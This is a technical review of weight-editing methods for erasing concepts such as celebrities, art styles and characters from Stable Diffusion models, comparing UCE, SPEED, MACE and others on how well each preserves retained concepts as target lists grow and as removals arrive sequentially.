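Li and colleagues argue that UCE's least-squares approach puts a "non-zero lower bound" on the preservation error, and that these errors accumulate as the target list grows. But the bound does not always hold. Suppose a target has the embedding (0, 1), and a retained concept and an anchor both have the embedding (1, 0). This case meets all the stated assumptions of the proof, yet UCE's edit leaves the output for the retained concept unchanged for any λ. The proof also relies on an unstated assumption, which fails in this case, that the retained embeddings still overlap with the targets after M⁻¹ is applied to them.

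More generally, an exact edit exists whenever the target and retained embeddings are all linearly independent, and UCE approaches it as λ shrinks to zero. The first row of the table is such a case. The conflict between the two sums becomes hard to avoid only when the two lists together hold more embeddings than there are dimensions, because the embeddings then can't all be independent.

In the celebrity test by Li and colleagues, the editor removes 100 people and lists 100 others to retain. That makes 200 embeddings in a space of 768 dimensions, so an exact edit should exist for both lists. But accuracy on the retained celebrities still fell to 20.92% with UCE. A shortage of dimensions for the listed names is therefore unlikely to have caused the drop.

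One possible cause is λ, which matters most when some of the embeddings are nearly dependent. Another is that the retained list covers far fewer vectors than users' prompts do. The name in "a sketch of Keanu Reeves" has a different vector from the name alone because the surrounding words affect it. Seo and colleagues fed each concept through thousands of sentence templates and modelled the resulting vectors as a spread rather than a single point. An edit that is exact for the bare name can still change the output for the name in a sentence, just as the exact edit for Snoopy changed the output for Mickey.

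### Editing only where no retained concept lies

SPEED replaces the compromise with a rule that retained outputs must not change at all. It confines the edit to the null space of the retained embeddings, which is the set of directions perpendicular to all of them. A matrix change that responds only to those directions gives zero for every retained embedding, so the retained outputs stay the same.

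Li and colleagues compute this space by applying a singular value decomposition to C₀C₀ᵀ, where the columns of C₀ are the retained embeddings. This yields d perpendicular directions, each with a singular value, where d is the number of entries in an embedding. The singular value is the sum of the squared dot products between that direction and the retained embeddings, so a value of zero means that no retained embedding has a component in that direction. They collect the zero-value directions as the columns of a matrix Û and form the projection P = ÛÛᵀ, which keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the null space.

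Replacing Δ with ΔP makes the preservation error vanish, because PC₀ = 0. The objective that remains is

‖(W + ΔP)C₁ − WC₊‖² + ‖ΔP‖²,

where C₁ holds the targets, C₊ holds their anchors, and the second term discourages large changes. This problem also has a closed-form solution. SPEED applies it only to the value projections, because these carry a picture's content.

The number of directions left for editing is

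d − rank(C₀),

where the rank is the number of independent retained embeddings. With d = 768 and 700 independent retained embeddings, 68 directions remain. They also limit the number of targets. The edit can see only the part of each target that lies in the null space, and at most 68 of those parts can be independent. An editor who wants exact results for 700 retained concepts can therefore demand arbitrary new outputs for at most 68 independent targets. A 69th target can have an exact solution only if its demand happens to agree with the others.

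Edits start to damage other concepts before the available directions run out. Let p be the part of a target's embedding that lies in the null space. The smallest exact edit moves an unlisted concept with embedding x by (p·x)/(p·p) times the distance it moves the target. In the two-dimensional example, p is (0, 0.6) and the ratio is 0.48/0.36, or 4/3. Each retained concept that resembles the target shortens p. If p has shrunk to length 0.1 and x extends 0.2 in the same direction, the unlisted concept moves twice as far as the target. SPEED's penalty on large changes limits this effect, but it also reduces how far the target moves, so the edit may fail to remove the target.

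The lists of retained concepts that Li and colleagues use each have more entries than the embeddings have dimensions (768), so either list could fill every dimension and leave nothing to edit. For cartoon characters, they collected the 1,352 fictional characters whose Wikipedia pages had at least 500,000 views between 2020 and 2023. For artists, they took 1,734 styles from Gandikota and colleagues.

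The standard solution is to treat small singular values as zero. Li and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.1 for short target lists and at 0.0001 for the celebrity test. A direction with a singular value just under 0.1 still overlaps with the retained concepts, so editing along it slightly changes their outputs. Li and colleagues show that the basic null-space method protects other concepts well when the retained list is short but damages them as the list grows. The editor must choose between a short list that omits concepts people will ask for and a long list whose concepts are only approximately protected.

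### Three repairs and what each contributes

SPEED's main repair is a filter that shortens the retained list. It first computes the edit that the targets would need if there were nothing to preserve, then measures how far this edit would move each concept on the list. It keeps only those whose squared movement is above the list's average. For a single target t, the movement of c works out as

W(a − t) · (t·c)/(1 + ‖t‖²),

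so the filter keeps the concepts whose dot product with the target is largest in size. These are the concepts that ordinary fine-tuning would damage most. Dropping the others frees directions for the edit.

Another repair widens the protection around each concept that survives the filter. SPEED makes ten copies of the concept's embedding and adds random noise to each, but only in the direction that W shrinks most. The layer's output for each copy therefore stays close to the original, and the copy keeps roughly the same meaning. Because all the noise lies in one direction, the copies together use up at most one extra dimension. The copies may also help simply by giving the concept more weight. Under the equations as written, ten near-copies raise its weight in C₀C₀ᵀ up to elevenfold, which lifts more directions above the cut-off, where the edit can't affect them.

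SPEED's remaining repair adds an exact constraint that keeps the outputs for two inputs unchanged, because a change to either output would affect every picture. One input is the marker at the start of each prompt. CLIP processes text from left to right, so later words cannot affect the marker's embedding, which is the same in all prompts. The other is the empty prompt, which the generator uses as a baseline for comparison at every denoising step.

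Li and colleagues tested these repairs by removing Van Gogh's style. The table shows the CLIP score for Van Gogh, which was 28.75 before the edit, and how much other pictures changed. The four other styles are those of Picasso, Monet, Gauguin and Caravaggio. The last row gives UCE's results on the same test, with its FID averaged over those four styles.

| Version | CLIP score, Van Gogh | FID, four other styles | FID, everyday captions |
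|---|---|---|---|
| Null space only | 27.20 | 50.43 | 26.33 |
| With the two fixed inputs | 27.20 | 48.17 | 24.95 |
| With fixed inputs and filter | 26.68 | 38.02 | 20.57 |
| With fixed inputs, filter and randomly perturbed copies | 26.30 | 32.62 | 20.99 |
| Full SPEED, with copies perturbed in one direction | 26.29 | 29.35 | 20.36 |
| UCE | 28.10 | 44.46 | 19.63 |

The null-space rule alone changed other pictures more than UCE did, so SPEED's advantage does not come from the rule itself. However, UCE removed less of Van Gogh, which makes preservation easier, so the comparison somewhat favors UCE. FID on the other styles fell by 21 points. The filter accounted for about 10 of these, the perturbed copies for another 9, and the fixed inputs for about 2. The filter also strengthened the removal, as one would expect if a shorter list leaves the edit more room.

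This test removed only one style, and filtering was easy because most of the 1,734 artists are far from Van Gogh. Removing a long list of celebrities would be harder, because the filter would still discard everyone below the average, including people who need protection. Filtering makes better use of the limited number of directions but doesn't add any.

### The argument that no linear update can do both

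In *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument that covers any fixed change to the key and value projections, whether it comes from a formula or from training. Either way, the result is a matrix Δ added to W, and it acts on every prompt.

They begin with an upper bound on how much a cross-attention layer's output can change. The bound is a weighted sum of ‖ΔE‖ for the key and value matrices, where Δ is the edit to each matrix and E contains the embeddings of all the tokens in a prompt. An editor therefore wants ‖ΔE‖ to be small for prompts about concepts it should preserve, but needs it to be large for prompts about the concept it is removing. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the coefficient for key changes was much larger than the one for value changes, which gives some support to SPEED's decision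 to leave the key matrices unchanged.

Next they ask how large ‖ΔE‖ will be on average for retained concepts. They assume that the embeddings of these concepts come from a mixture of Gaussian distributions, that is, from several round clouds of points. For one token from a cloud with centre μ and spread σ, the average is

E‖Δe‖² = σ²‖Δ‖² + ‖Δμ‖²,

where ‖Δ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries in Δ. An edit can make the second term zero by keeping the centre of each cloud in its null space. The first term remains as long as Δ is not zero and the cloud has some width, because a round cloud extends in every direction and so also in those that the edit uses.

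The same formula shows how the damage grows with the number of targets, although Lee and colleagues do not use it for this. Suppose n targets have perpendicular embeddings of length 1, and each needs a shift of size s. Then ‖Δ‖² must be at least ns². The average squared movement of a retained token is therefore at least nσ²s², so the minimum typical movement grows with the square root of n. Going from one removal to 100 multiplies that minimum by ten.

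Lee and colleagues conclude only that such updates "may not" preserve other concepts. Seo and colleagues, whose paper shares three authors with theirs, later credited the work with revealing "theoretical limits of linear module updates", which sounds more final than the theorem is. There are three reasons for caution:

- **The layer's limit is an upper one.** A large value permits a large change in the output without forcing one. Lee and colleagues also assume that a change in the layer's output changes the picture.
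- **The spread may be small.** The theorem puts no number on σ. If the clouds are narrow and their centres lie in the null space, even a strong edit does little harm.
- **The clouds may not be round.** Seo and colleagues found that the embeddings of one concept across many sentences have extremely low rank, meaning that they vary in only a few directions. They also found more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce, so they fitted a different distribution.

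Whether SPEED can work in principle depends on the shape of the clouds. If retained concepts leave some directions empty, an edit in those directions doesn't damage them, and the first term of the formula is zero. But thousands of concepts together may not have low rank even if each one does. If each retained concept varied in five directions and no two concepts shared any, 153 concepts would take up 765 of the 768 dimensions. Real concepts do share directions, so the true capacity is larger, but counting only one direction per retained name overestimates it. So the argument of Lee and colleagues is weak for a short retained list and becomes stronger as the list approaches everything a user might type.

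This argument also doesn't apply to a gated correction, which depends on the prompt and so is not a fixed matrix. Lee and colleagues propose a gated module, but they concede that a perfect switch between target and retained prompts is infeasible.

### How many weights change matters less than what they share

UCE edits only two kinds of matrix but still degrades pictures badly when the target list is long. This is a counterexample to Lyu and colleagues' suggestion that parameter drift causes the damage, because changing fewer parameters should then reduce it.

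In a comparison by Lee and colleagues, the number of weights a method edits was a poor guide to the damage it did. They removed 50 celebrities with several methods and measured FID on 30,000 everyday captions, for which the unedited model scores 14.04. UCE scored 97.09, while ESD-u, which trains far more weights, scored 15.98. ESD-x edits the same kind of layer as UCE but scored 14.40.

A face detector still recognised 21.20% of the target celebrities after ESD-u and 7.30% after ESD-x, but only 0.09% after UCE. UCE also preserved more of the celebrities meant to be kept than ESD-u or ESD-x did. The comparison therefore shows only that editing a small set of weights does not by itself prevent damage, not that changing more weights is safer. The test of SPEED's repairs is consistent with this, since the FID on other styles fell from 50.43 to 29.35 while the method still edited the same matrices.

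Editing a small set of weights can do so much damage because every token of every prompt passes through them. The weights have no separate row or column for Snoopy that an editor could change. An edit can affect two concepts differently only through the directions of their embeddings.

Similar targets make this sharing worse, because the edit starts to act on what they have in common. Suppose every celebrity's embedding has length 1 and any two have a dot product of 0.5. Each embedding then has a part common to all celebrities and an equally long part unique to that person. Suppose an editor removes n celebrities by mapping them to "person", using the smallest exact edit and no list of concepts to retain. For any other celebrity, this edit replaces a fraction n/(n + 1) of the shared part with the anchor, which is 50% after one removal, 91% after ten and 99% after a hundred.

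The first few removals cause most of this damage, and later ones add little because there is hardly anything left to replace. Redirecting the shared part once takes a smaller change to the weights than redirecting a hundred people separately, so the least-squares solution tends towards it. Damage to unrelated concepts follows the slower square-root pattern. Putting the other celebrities on the retained list prevents the edit from redirecting the shared part. The edit must then separate each target from them along directions specific to that target, and a 768-number embedding has only 768 independent directions to divide between the people it removes and the people it keeps.

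## How much is lost in practice at ten, a hundred and two thousand concepts?

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of how damage grows in joint removal. They removed 10, 50 and 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, starting from the original model each time, and measured how well each edited model could still draw 100 other celebrities. Each longer target list includes the shorter ones, and the anchor is always "person". All the names came from the list of 200 that Lu and colleagues compiled for MACE. Many share a first name, so the edit has to remove Amy Adams, for example, but keep Amy Poehler, Amy Schumer and Amy Winehouse.

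Each edited model generated 500 pictures of celebrities targeted for removal and 500 of celebrities meant to be kept, from prompts such as "a sketch of [name]". The table gives the percentage of pictures that a face detector matched to the right person. Concept Ablation is a fine-tuning method, and RECE is a closed-form edit like UCE.

| Method | Retained, 10 removed | Retained, 50 removed | Retained, 100 removed | Targets, 100 removed |
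|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.66 | 89.66 | 89.66 | 90.18 |
| Concept Ablation | 77.89 | 75.44 | 58.82 | 42.86 |
| UCE | 71.19 | 31.94 | 20.92 | 0.00 |
| RECE | 67.43 | 19.77 | 23.71 | 2.43 |
| MACE | 87.73 | 84.31 | 80.20 | 4.80 |
| SPEED | 89.09 | 88.48 | 85.54 | 5.87 |

Compared with the unedited model, UCE lost 18 points of retained accuracy after removing 10 concepts, 58 after 50 and 69 after 100. MACE lost 2, 5 and 9 points, and SPEED lost 1, 1 and 4. All three lost more accuracy as the number of concepts grew, as Lyu and colleagues had claimed in 2023. But at 100 concepts UCE had lost about 17 times as much as SPEED, so in this range the choice of editing method mattered more than the number of concepts.

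SPEED's lead over MACE is less certain. With about 500 pictures, chance can move a percentage near 88 by almost three points in either direction. That could explain the gap between the two methods at 10 removals and all of SPEED's loss up to 50 removals. The five-point gap at 100 is harder to attribute to chance.

Li and colleagues measured retention on the same 100 celebrities they had listed for SPEED to protect. The test therefore shows that the protection works for listed names, but it is weak evidence about unlisted celebrities.

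### Damage to everyday pictures

Li and colleagues also had each model generate pictures from 1,000 captions in MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes. Here they computed FID between the edited model's pictures and the original model's.

| Method | CLIP score, 10 removed | 50 removed | 100 removed | FID, 10 removed | 50 removed | 100 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
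| Unedited model | 26.53 | 26.53 | 26.53 | – | – | – |
| Concept Ablation | 25.60 | 14.30 | 14.93 | 42.12 | 255.36 | 235.27 |
| UCE | 24.07 | 13.45 | 13.49 | 83.81 | 209.93 | 185.46 |
| RECE | 16.75 | 13.49 | 12.09 | 170.65 | 213.39 | 177.57 |
| MACE | 26.36 | 25.45 | 24.80 | 37.25 | 45.31 | 50.41 |
| SPEED | 26.47 | 26.46 | 26.22 | 30.02 | 39.23 | 44.97 |

By 50 removals, UCE, RECE and Concept Ablation had lost about half their CLIP score, so their pictures had little to do with the captions. Their FID then improved between 50 and 100 removals even though the pictures hardly matched the captions any better, so FID no longer tracks the damage after a collapse this severe.

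SPEED's CLIP score barely changed, which means its images still matched their captions, but its FID rose from 30 to 45 as they became less like what the original model would have generated. MACE did slightly worse on both measures, even though, as Lu and colleagues explain, its preservation term protects MS-COCO captions by default.

After 50 removals, Concept Ablation's everyday pictures had collapsed, but the detector still recognised 75% of the retained celebrities. The likely explanation is that Li and colleagues counted only the pictures in which the detector found a face. Any share of all 500 pictures would be a multiple of 0.2%, but only one of the edited models' retained figures (MACE's 80.20%) is one. If they did count this way, missing faces didn't lower a model's retained accuracy, so that measure understates the damage done by the worst methods.

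### The same test run by another group

Seo and colleagues also removed 50 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the same face detector and names from the same list. Their results match those of Li and colleagues for some methods and contradict them for others.

| Method | Retained, Li and colleagues | Retained, Seo and colleagues | Targets, Li and colleagues | Targets, Seo and colleagues |
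|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.66 | 90.86 | 93.08 | 91.35 |
| UCE | 31.94 | 1.43 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| MACE | 84.31 | 84.64 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| SPEED | 88.48 | 73.82 | 3.46 | 3.75 |

The two groups got almost the same figures for the unedited model and for MACE, so the prompts and the detector can't be the main reason for the disagreement. The disagreement is limited to UCE and SPEED, and it changes the ranking: SPEED is 4 points better than MACE in one paper and 11 points worse in the other.

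For SPEED, the most likely cause is the cut-off that decides which directions count as free for editing. Seo and colleagues report a cut-off of 0.1, whereas Li and colleagues used 0.0001 for celebrities. A higher cut-off should do more damage to retained concepts, and Seo and colleagues' results do show more damage.

The two papers may also have used different protected lists. Li and colleagues protected the same 100 celebrities they tested. Seo and colleagues describe SPEED's settings in some detail but do not name a protected list there. If their list left out the tested celebrities, 73.82% would be closer to the result for a person who isn't on the list.

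UCE's results are harder to explain. Seo and colleagues count a retained celebrity as preserved only if the detector is at least 90% confident, but they count a target as still present at any confidence. This rule lowers the preservation score only slightly when the faces are clear, as MACE's score shows, but it could lower it a lot when an edit has distorted them. However, they also set UCE's λ very high, at 70,000, so that it could remove thousands of concepts. A larger λ makes the edit smaller, so if they used this value at 50 concepts too, it should have reduced the damage.

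The choice of anchors probably accounts for only a few points of UCE's 30-point gap. When Seo and colleagues replaced generic anchors such as "a person" with tailored ones in their own method, retained accuracy rose from 86.48% to 89.37%.

Both groups ran their rivals' methods themselves, and each found that its own method performed best. Li and colleagues used the published default settings, except for MACE at 50 celebrities, which had no defaults, so they chose a preservation weight. Seo and colleagues adapted the rivals' code and tuned some of the settings. Neither group had an obvious reason to tune a rival's method for as long as its inventors would have. With SPEED at 50 concepts, retained accuracy falls by about 1 point when its inventors run it and by 17 points when a competitor does.

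### UCE's own result with artists

Gandikota and colleagues found in their artist test that image quality held for up to 100 removals, which seems to conflict with both celebrity tests. The table gives their results on 30,000 MS-COCO captions. FID here compares the generated images with real photographs.

| Artists removed | Artists protected | CLIP score | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unedited) | – | 31.32 | – | 14.49 |
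| 1 | 999 | 31.35 | 0.05 | 14.37 |
| 10 | 990 | 31.48 | 0.13 | 15.56 |
| 50 | 950 | 31.22 | 0.22 | 15.10 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 0.30 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 500 | 21.06 | 0.44 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.79 | 0.47 | 85.48 |

With 50 artists removed, the FID is 15.10. With 50 celebrities removed, Seo and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both report an FID of 97.09 for UCE on this kind of test. The artist and celebrity tests differ in the kind of concept removed, in the anchor, which is "art" for the artists, and in the protected lists. Gandikota and colleagues protected 19 artists for each one they removed, while the celebrity test of Li and colleagues protected only two names per target at 50 removals and one at 100. UCE's pictures of everyday scenes collapsed at 500 artists, where there was also only one protected artist for each one removed.

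This pattern suggests that UCE needs a protected list much longer than its target list. The experiment can't confirm this, because every artist added to one list is taken from the other, so the lengths of the two lists always change together. Gandikota and colleagues blame the number of removals, and suggest that a model needs a "critical mass of artists" to keep its general abilities.

The images were also less stable up to 100 removed artists than the FID suggests. LPIPS rose sixfold between 1 and 100 removals, by which point it was most of the way to its value at 1,000. The images still looked realistic and mostly matched their captions, but they differed from those the original model would have generated.

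### The claim of a thousand edits

In *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), Xiong, Wu and colleagues claimed that a weight edit could handle up to 1,000 concepts. They agreed that UCE's quality drops sharply beyond 100. Their method, EMCID, edits the text encoder's feed-forward layers instead of the cross-attention projections, because earlier research on language models had found factual knowledge in such layers.

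EMCID first trains a small offset to one layer's output for each concept separately, so that the old name has the effect of its replacement. With the offset, the encoder's summary of the prompt should match its summary of the replacement prompt, and the generator should predict the same noise for both. EMCID then uses a closed-form equation much like UCE's to write all the offsets into the weights, one layer after another.

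This design should have more capacity because it spreads the edit over several layers and, in Stable Diffusion 1.4, edits matrices that each take 3,072 inputs, compared with 768 for a cross-attention projection. The equation also protects activations typical of a large set of image captions, so the editor doesn't have to guess which names users will type.

However, the 1,000 edits may not all be removals. Xiong and colleagues' benchmark goes up to 300 concepts, all object classes from the ImageNet picture collection. Its main task replaces each class with one of its five nearest neighbours, as measured by CLIP. Replacing a class with a similar one changes the target less than deleting it would, so it should do less harm to other concepts. The benchmark can also test removal by using an empty replacement. Neither Li and colleagues' celebrity comparison nor Seo and colleagues' larger test includes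 EMCID, so the claim that it scales rests on its inventors' own experiments.

### Two thousand concepts

Seo and colleagues removed 2,072 targets from Stable Diffusion 1.4: 949 celebrities, 693 artistic styles and 430 characters. The test also covered 325 other celebrities, 430 other styles and 279 other characters. Each of the 203 human raters saw 40 pictures from edited models, each beside the original model's picture. The raters didn't know which method had made a picture or whether the concept was a target.

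The table gives the share of pictures in which raters still saw the concept. SAFREE is a prompt-level method, CPE is the gated module of Lee and colleagues, and ETC is the add-on module that Seo and colleagues propose.

| Method | Celebrities, targets | Celebrities, retained | Styles, targets | Styles, retained | Characters, targets | Characters, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.200 | 0.278 | 0.254 | 0.240 | 0.207 | 0.140 |
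| MACE | 0.396 | 0.468 | 0.310 | 0.317 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| SPEED | 0.216 | 0.217 | 0.143 | 0.194 | 0.098 | 0.127 |
| SAFREE | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.831 | 0.866 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| CPE | 0.164 | 0.544 | 0.224 | 0.600 | 0.115 | 0.430 |
| ETC | 0.099 | 0.688 | 0.130 | 0.719 | 0.130 | 0.719 |

At 2,072 concepts, SPEED kept 21.7% of the celebrities it was meant to keep and 21.6% of those it was meant to remove, so it suppressed both groups about equally. At 100 celebrities, the detector had recognised retained people about 80 percentage points more often than targets. UCE and MACE also failed to separate the two groups well at 2,072 concepts. Their largest gap in any domain was 8 points, and for characters, UCE's targets survived more often than its retained concepts.

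If the responses were spread evenly, each figure in the table rests on about 226 of them, so a gap of 8 points could be chance. SAFREE doesn't separate the two groups either, but it errs in the other direction by leaving nearly everything in place. Seo and colleagues report no ratings for the unedited model, but SAFREE's score of 0.901 on retained celebrities suggests that even a nearly untouched model scores about 0.9.

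The raters also judged that quality had held up in 29% of UCE's pictures of retained celebrities, 60% of SPEED's, 70% of MACE's and 94% of ETC's. On everyday captions, MACE's CLIP score fell from 31.34 to 18.24 and its FID rose from 14.04 to 88.34. UCE reached a similar level in its own paper after removing 1,000 artists.

As a check, Seo and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images, on the same pictures. For SPEED, it detected the celebrities meant to be kept in 26% of pictures and those meant to be removed in 20%. For styles, both figures were 19%. MACE showed a larger gap for characters, with 38% for those meant to be kept and 20% for those meant to be removed. These percentages depend on the judge, though. Qwen detected the retained style in 63% of MACE's pictures, about twice as often as the human raters did.

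SPEED may again have been at a disadvantage, because Seo and colleagues used the same cut-off of 0.1. But a lower cut-off is unlikely to solve the problem fully, because it would leave the edit with even fewer than 768 directions for removing 2,072 targets.

The test is also harsh because the target list contains about 41% of all the concepts in the three pools. If each concept has seven close neighbours and the targets are random, as assumed earlier, only about 2% of the retained concepts would have none of their neighbours on the target list. But the task isn't impossible, since CPE kept a gap of 32 to 38 points between retained concepts and targets, and ETC kept a gap of 59.

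Nobody has measured where between 100 and 2,072 concepts the gap in scores between retained and target concepts disappears. One test used only celebrities and a face detector, while the other used three kinds of concept and human judgement, and different groups chose the settings. The fall in SPEED's retained score from 85.5% to 21.7% therefore can't be treated as two points on the same curve. The disappearance of the gap is stronger evidence, because the same edited model produced both the retained and target pictures and the same raters judged them.

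### 515 concepts on a newer model

Almost all of these measurements come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model. The exception is a second test by Seo and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a transformer-based generator from 2024. They removed 250 celebrities, 151 styles and 114 characters, and 153 raters judged the results. The test left out three methods, UCE, MACE and CPE.

| Method | Celebrities, targets | Celebrities, retained | Styles, targets | Styles, retained | Characters, targets | Characters, retained |
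|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEED | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.129 | 0.195 | 0.465 | 0.375 |
| SAFREE | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.939 | 0.921 | 0.942 | 0.938 |
| ETC | 0.231 | 0.729 | 0.281 | 0.740 | 0.117 | 0.693 |

With a quarter as many targets, SPEED again showed almost no preference for retained concepts. Picture quality was worse than in the larger test. Raters judged that quality had held up in only 19% of SPEED's pictures of retained celebrities and 21% of those of retained characters.

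SPEED's two celebrity scores are identical to three decimals, and the harmonic mean printed beside them is 0.502 when it should be 0.489, so at least one of the three numbers is probably a misprint. The scores for styles and characters are consistent with their harmonic means, and they show the same failure.

The number of targets may not be why SPEED did badly on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Li and colleagues designed it for cross-attention projections and had to adapt it to transformer-based generators. They reported a good balance between removal and preservation on Stable Diffusion 3, but based this on sample pictures. Seo and colleagues used the same SPEED settings on both models and reported no results for a shorter list of concepts on Stable Diffusion 3.5, so the method might have done as badly there with ten concepts as with 515.

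## What happens when removal requests keep arriving one after another?

When a new request arrives, a provider can either edit the current model again or return to the original model and jointly remove all the concepts requested so far. The tests with 100 celebrities and 2,072 concepts all used joint removal, so they don't measure how damage builds up over successive edits.

### Twelve removals in a row

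Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), a different group from the Lee and colleagues who built CPE, compared the two options directly in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They used Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of pictures that combine an object with an artistic style, such as a cat in the style of Van Gogh. Before any removals, the benchmark's classifiers recognise more than 98% of this model's pictures across 60 styles and 20 objects, so almost any later drop in recognition comes from the removals.

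They removed 12 styles in random order, one at a time. After each removal, they tested the model on 12 other styles and 8 objects that were never targets. In a second sequence, they removed the remaining 12 objects and used the same test set. They ran both sequences with two fine-tuning methods, Concept Ablation and SculpMem. SculpMem is a 2025 method for removing several concepts that uses a mask to limit which weights change.

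Both methods worked well for the first request. As more requests arrived, the targets stayed removed, but the model quickly lost styles and objects that nobody had asked to remove. In the sample pictures, the model could no longer draw anything meaningful after 12 removals. SculpMem held up much better than Concept Ablation but had also collapsed by the end. When Lee, Mai and colleagues removed the same twelve concepts together from the original model, it kept much more of its ability. The number of concepts therefore can't explain the collapse on its own.

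Sequences of six celebrities gave the same result, both with Concept Ablation and with ESD on the larger SDXL model.

### How far the weights drift

Lee, Mai and colleagues blame parameter drift, which they measure as the distance ‖θₙ − θ₀‖ between the weights after n removals and the original weights. Lyu and colleagues had suggested the same cause in 2023 but didn't measure it this way. After one removal, the sequential and joint models had drifted about equally far. With further removals, the sequential model moved steadily away from the original, while the joint model stayed at nearly the same distance however many concepts were removed. Separate models, each with one concept removed, had drifted about as far as the joint model.

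Suppose each removal moves the weights by one unit. Twelve removals then leave the weights about 3.5 units from where they started if their directions are unrelated, and 12 units away if they all point the same way. The joint model has all twelve concepts removed at a distance of about 1 unit.

In the first version of this comparison, sequential removal used a fixed number of training steps for each concept, while joint removal stopped as soon as it reached 99% removal accuracy. The sequential model might therefore have drifted further just because it trained for longer. Lee, Mai and colleagues then applied the same stopping rule to both. By the sixth concept, each had used 2,100 steps, and the sequential model had still drifted much further. They did not determine which property of joint training keeps the drift low.

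They also find that when two different targets have the same anchor, the weight changes that remove them are highly correlated, so the anchor determines the change more than the target does. This suggests that in joint training, one shift towards the anchor could serve many targets. In sequential training, each new request adds its own shift in a similar direction, and nothing in the loss pulls the weights back.

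To link drift to damage, they approximate the loss L on retained concepts near the original weights:

|L(θₙ) − L(θ₀)| ≤ ‖∇L‖·‖θₙ − θ₀‖ + ½‖H‖·‖θₙ − θ₀‖².

Here ∇L is the slope of the loss at the original weights and H is its curvature. The inequality shows that a model close to the original is safe, but not that a distant one is damaged, because a long move in a harmless direction wouldn't raise the loss. It also leaves out higher-order terms, which become important when the drift is large. Lee, Mai and colleagues estimated the curvature by nudging the weights in random directions, and found that it was very small near the original model and grew further out. But removals don't move the weights in random directions, so their estimate is a poor guide to how much damage a removal of a given size does.

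### The price of starting again

Joint removal avoids the drift, but a provider has to repeat it for every request. In the stopping-rule test, sequential removal of six concepts took 2,100 steps in total. Joint removal took 300 steps for the first concept alone, then 400, 800, 700, 1,300 and 2,100 steps for lists of two to six concepts. A provider who started again at each request would run all six of these, for a total of 5,600 steps. The sixth request alone would take 2,100 steps, compared with 200 under sequential removal.

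The gap widens as requests accumulate. If the compute for a joint run is proportional to the length of its list, rerunning it on the full list after each of 100 requests takes about 50 times as much compute as handling them sequentially. Running it once every ten requests would reduce that to 5.5 times, but people would wait longer for their removals.

This problem mainly affects fine-tuning, because a closed-form edit such as UCE takes so little compute that a provider can start again for every request.

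### Holding each step back

For providers who do edit sequentially, Lee, Mai and colleagues tested several additions to existing removal methods:

- **A penalty on change.** The loss grows with the distance between the new weights and those left by the previous request.
- **Selective fine-tuning.** Training changes only the weights that matter most for the current removal, judged by the product of each weight and its gradient.
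- **Model merging.** The editor removes each concept separately from the original model, keeps only the largest weight changes from each removal, and averages the results into one model.
- **Gradient projection.** Each training step ignores the directions that the target shares with similar concepts.

Gradient projection applies the null-space idea to training. In the gradient step for "horse", −αghᵀ, the editor replaces h with its component perpendicular to the embeddings of "donkey" and other neighbours, so the step no longer changes their outputs. A language model proposes the neighbours, and the editor uses only those whose embeddings are close to the target's.

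All four additions reduced drift and preserved more of the concepts meant to be kept. Among the first three, model merging gave the best retention overall. Gradient projection did best on concepts of the same kind as the targets, which were the hardest to preserve throughout. When the targets were objects, however, it preserved styles slightly less well than merging and selective fine-tuning did. Combining projection with one of the other additions helped further. On SDXL, merging did better than projection.

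Merging works, but it isn't really sequential editing, because every removal starts from the original model and the provider combines the stored changes afterwards. Averaging the changes could also leave some concepts in place. When Lee, Mai and colleagues blended the original weights with the edited ones, the target stayed fully visible over a wide range of mixtures and then vanished abruptly at a threshold. A plain average of twelve unrelated changes would apply each at a twelfth of its strength, which could be below the threshold for some targets.

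### Ten removals, thirteen methods

George, Murata and colleagues (2025) ran a wider comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*. They removed ten concepts one after another: Pikachu, Brad Pitt, golf balls, Van Gogh's style, apples, Spiderman, Lionel Messi, cartoon style, bananas and Mickey Mouse. They averaged the results over five random orders.

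Qwen2.5-VL, which Seo and colleagues also used, judged every picture. In the table, "removed" is the percentage of pictures without the target, "related" is accuracy on concepts close to the targets, and "general" is accuracy on unrelated prompts. The unedited model scores 89%. AGE searches for a suitable anchor for each target, DUGE is designed for repeated removals, and LACU is the method George and colleagues propose.

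| Method | Removed, after 1 | Removed, after 10 | Related, after 1 | Related, after 10 | General, after 1 | General, after 5 | General, after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 99 | 96 | 65 | 8 | 39 | 26 | 5 |
| MACE | 99 | 97 | 69 | 3 | 83 | 3 | 2 |
| ESD-x | 99 | 96 | 55 | 9 | 77 | 28 | 8 |
| AGE | 99 | 99 | 49 | 15 | 82 | 55 | 23 |
| Concept Ablation | 95 | 90 | 73 | 34 | 84 | 64 | 34 |
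| SculpMem | 96 | 73 | 70 | 58 | 84 | 78 | 67 |
| DUGE | 96 | 74 | 70 | 62 | 85 | 80 | 73 |
| Gradient projection | 99 | 83 | 68 | 61 | 85 | 78 | 71 |
| LACU | 99 | 90 | 84 | 72 | 89 | 87 | 87 |

MACE shows the largest difference between joint and sequential removal. In the test by Li and colleagues, a detector still recognised 80% of the retained celebrities after MACE had removed 100 others at once. In the sequential test, the general accuracy of the MACE-edited model fell to 3% after five removals. The tests use different concepts and judges, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. MACE was built to merge many removals in one operation, and it evidently works badly when applied again to a model it has already edited.

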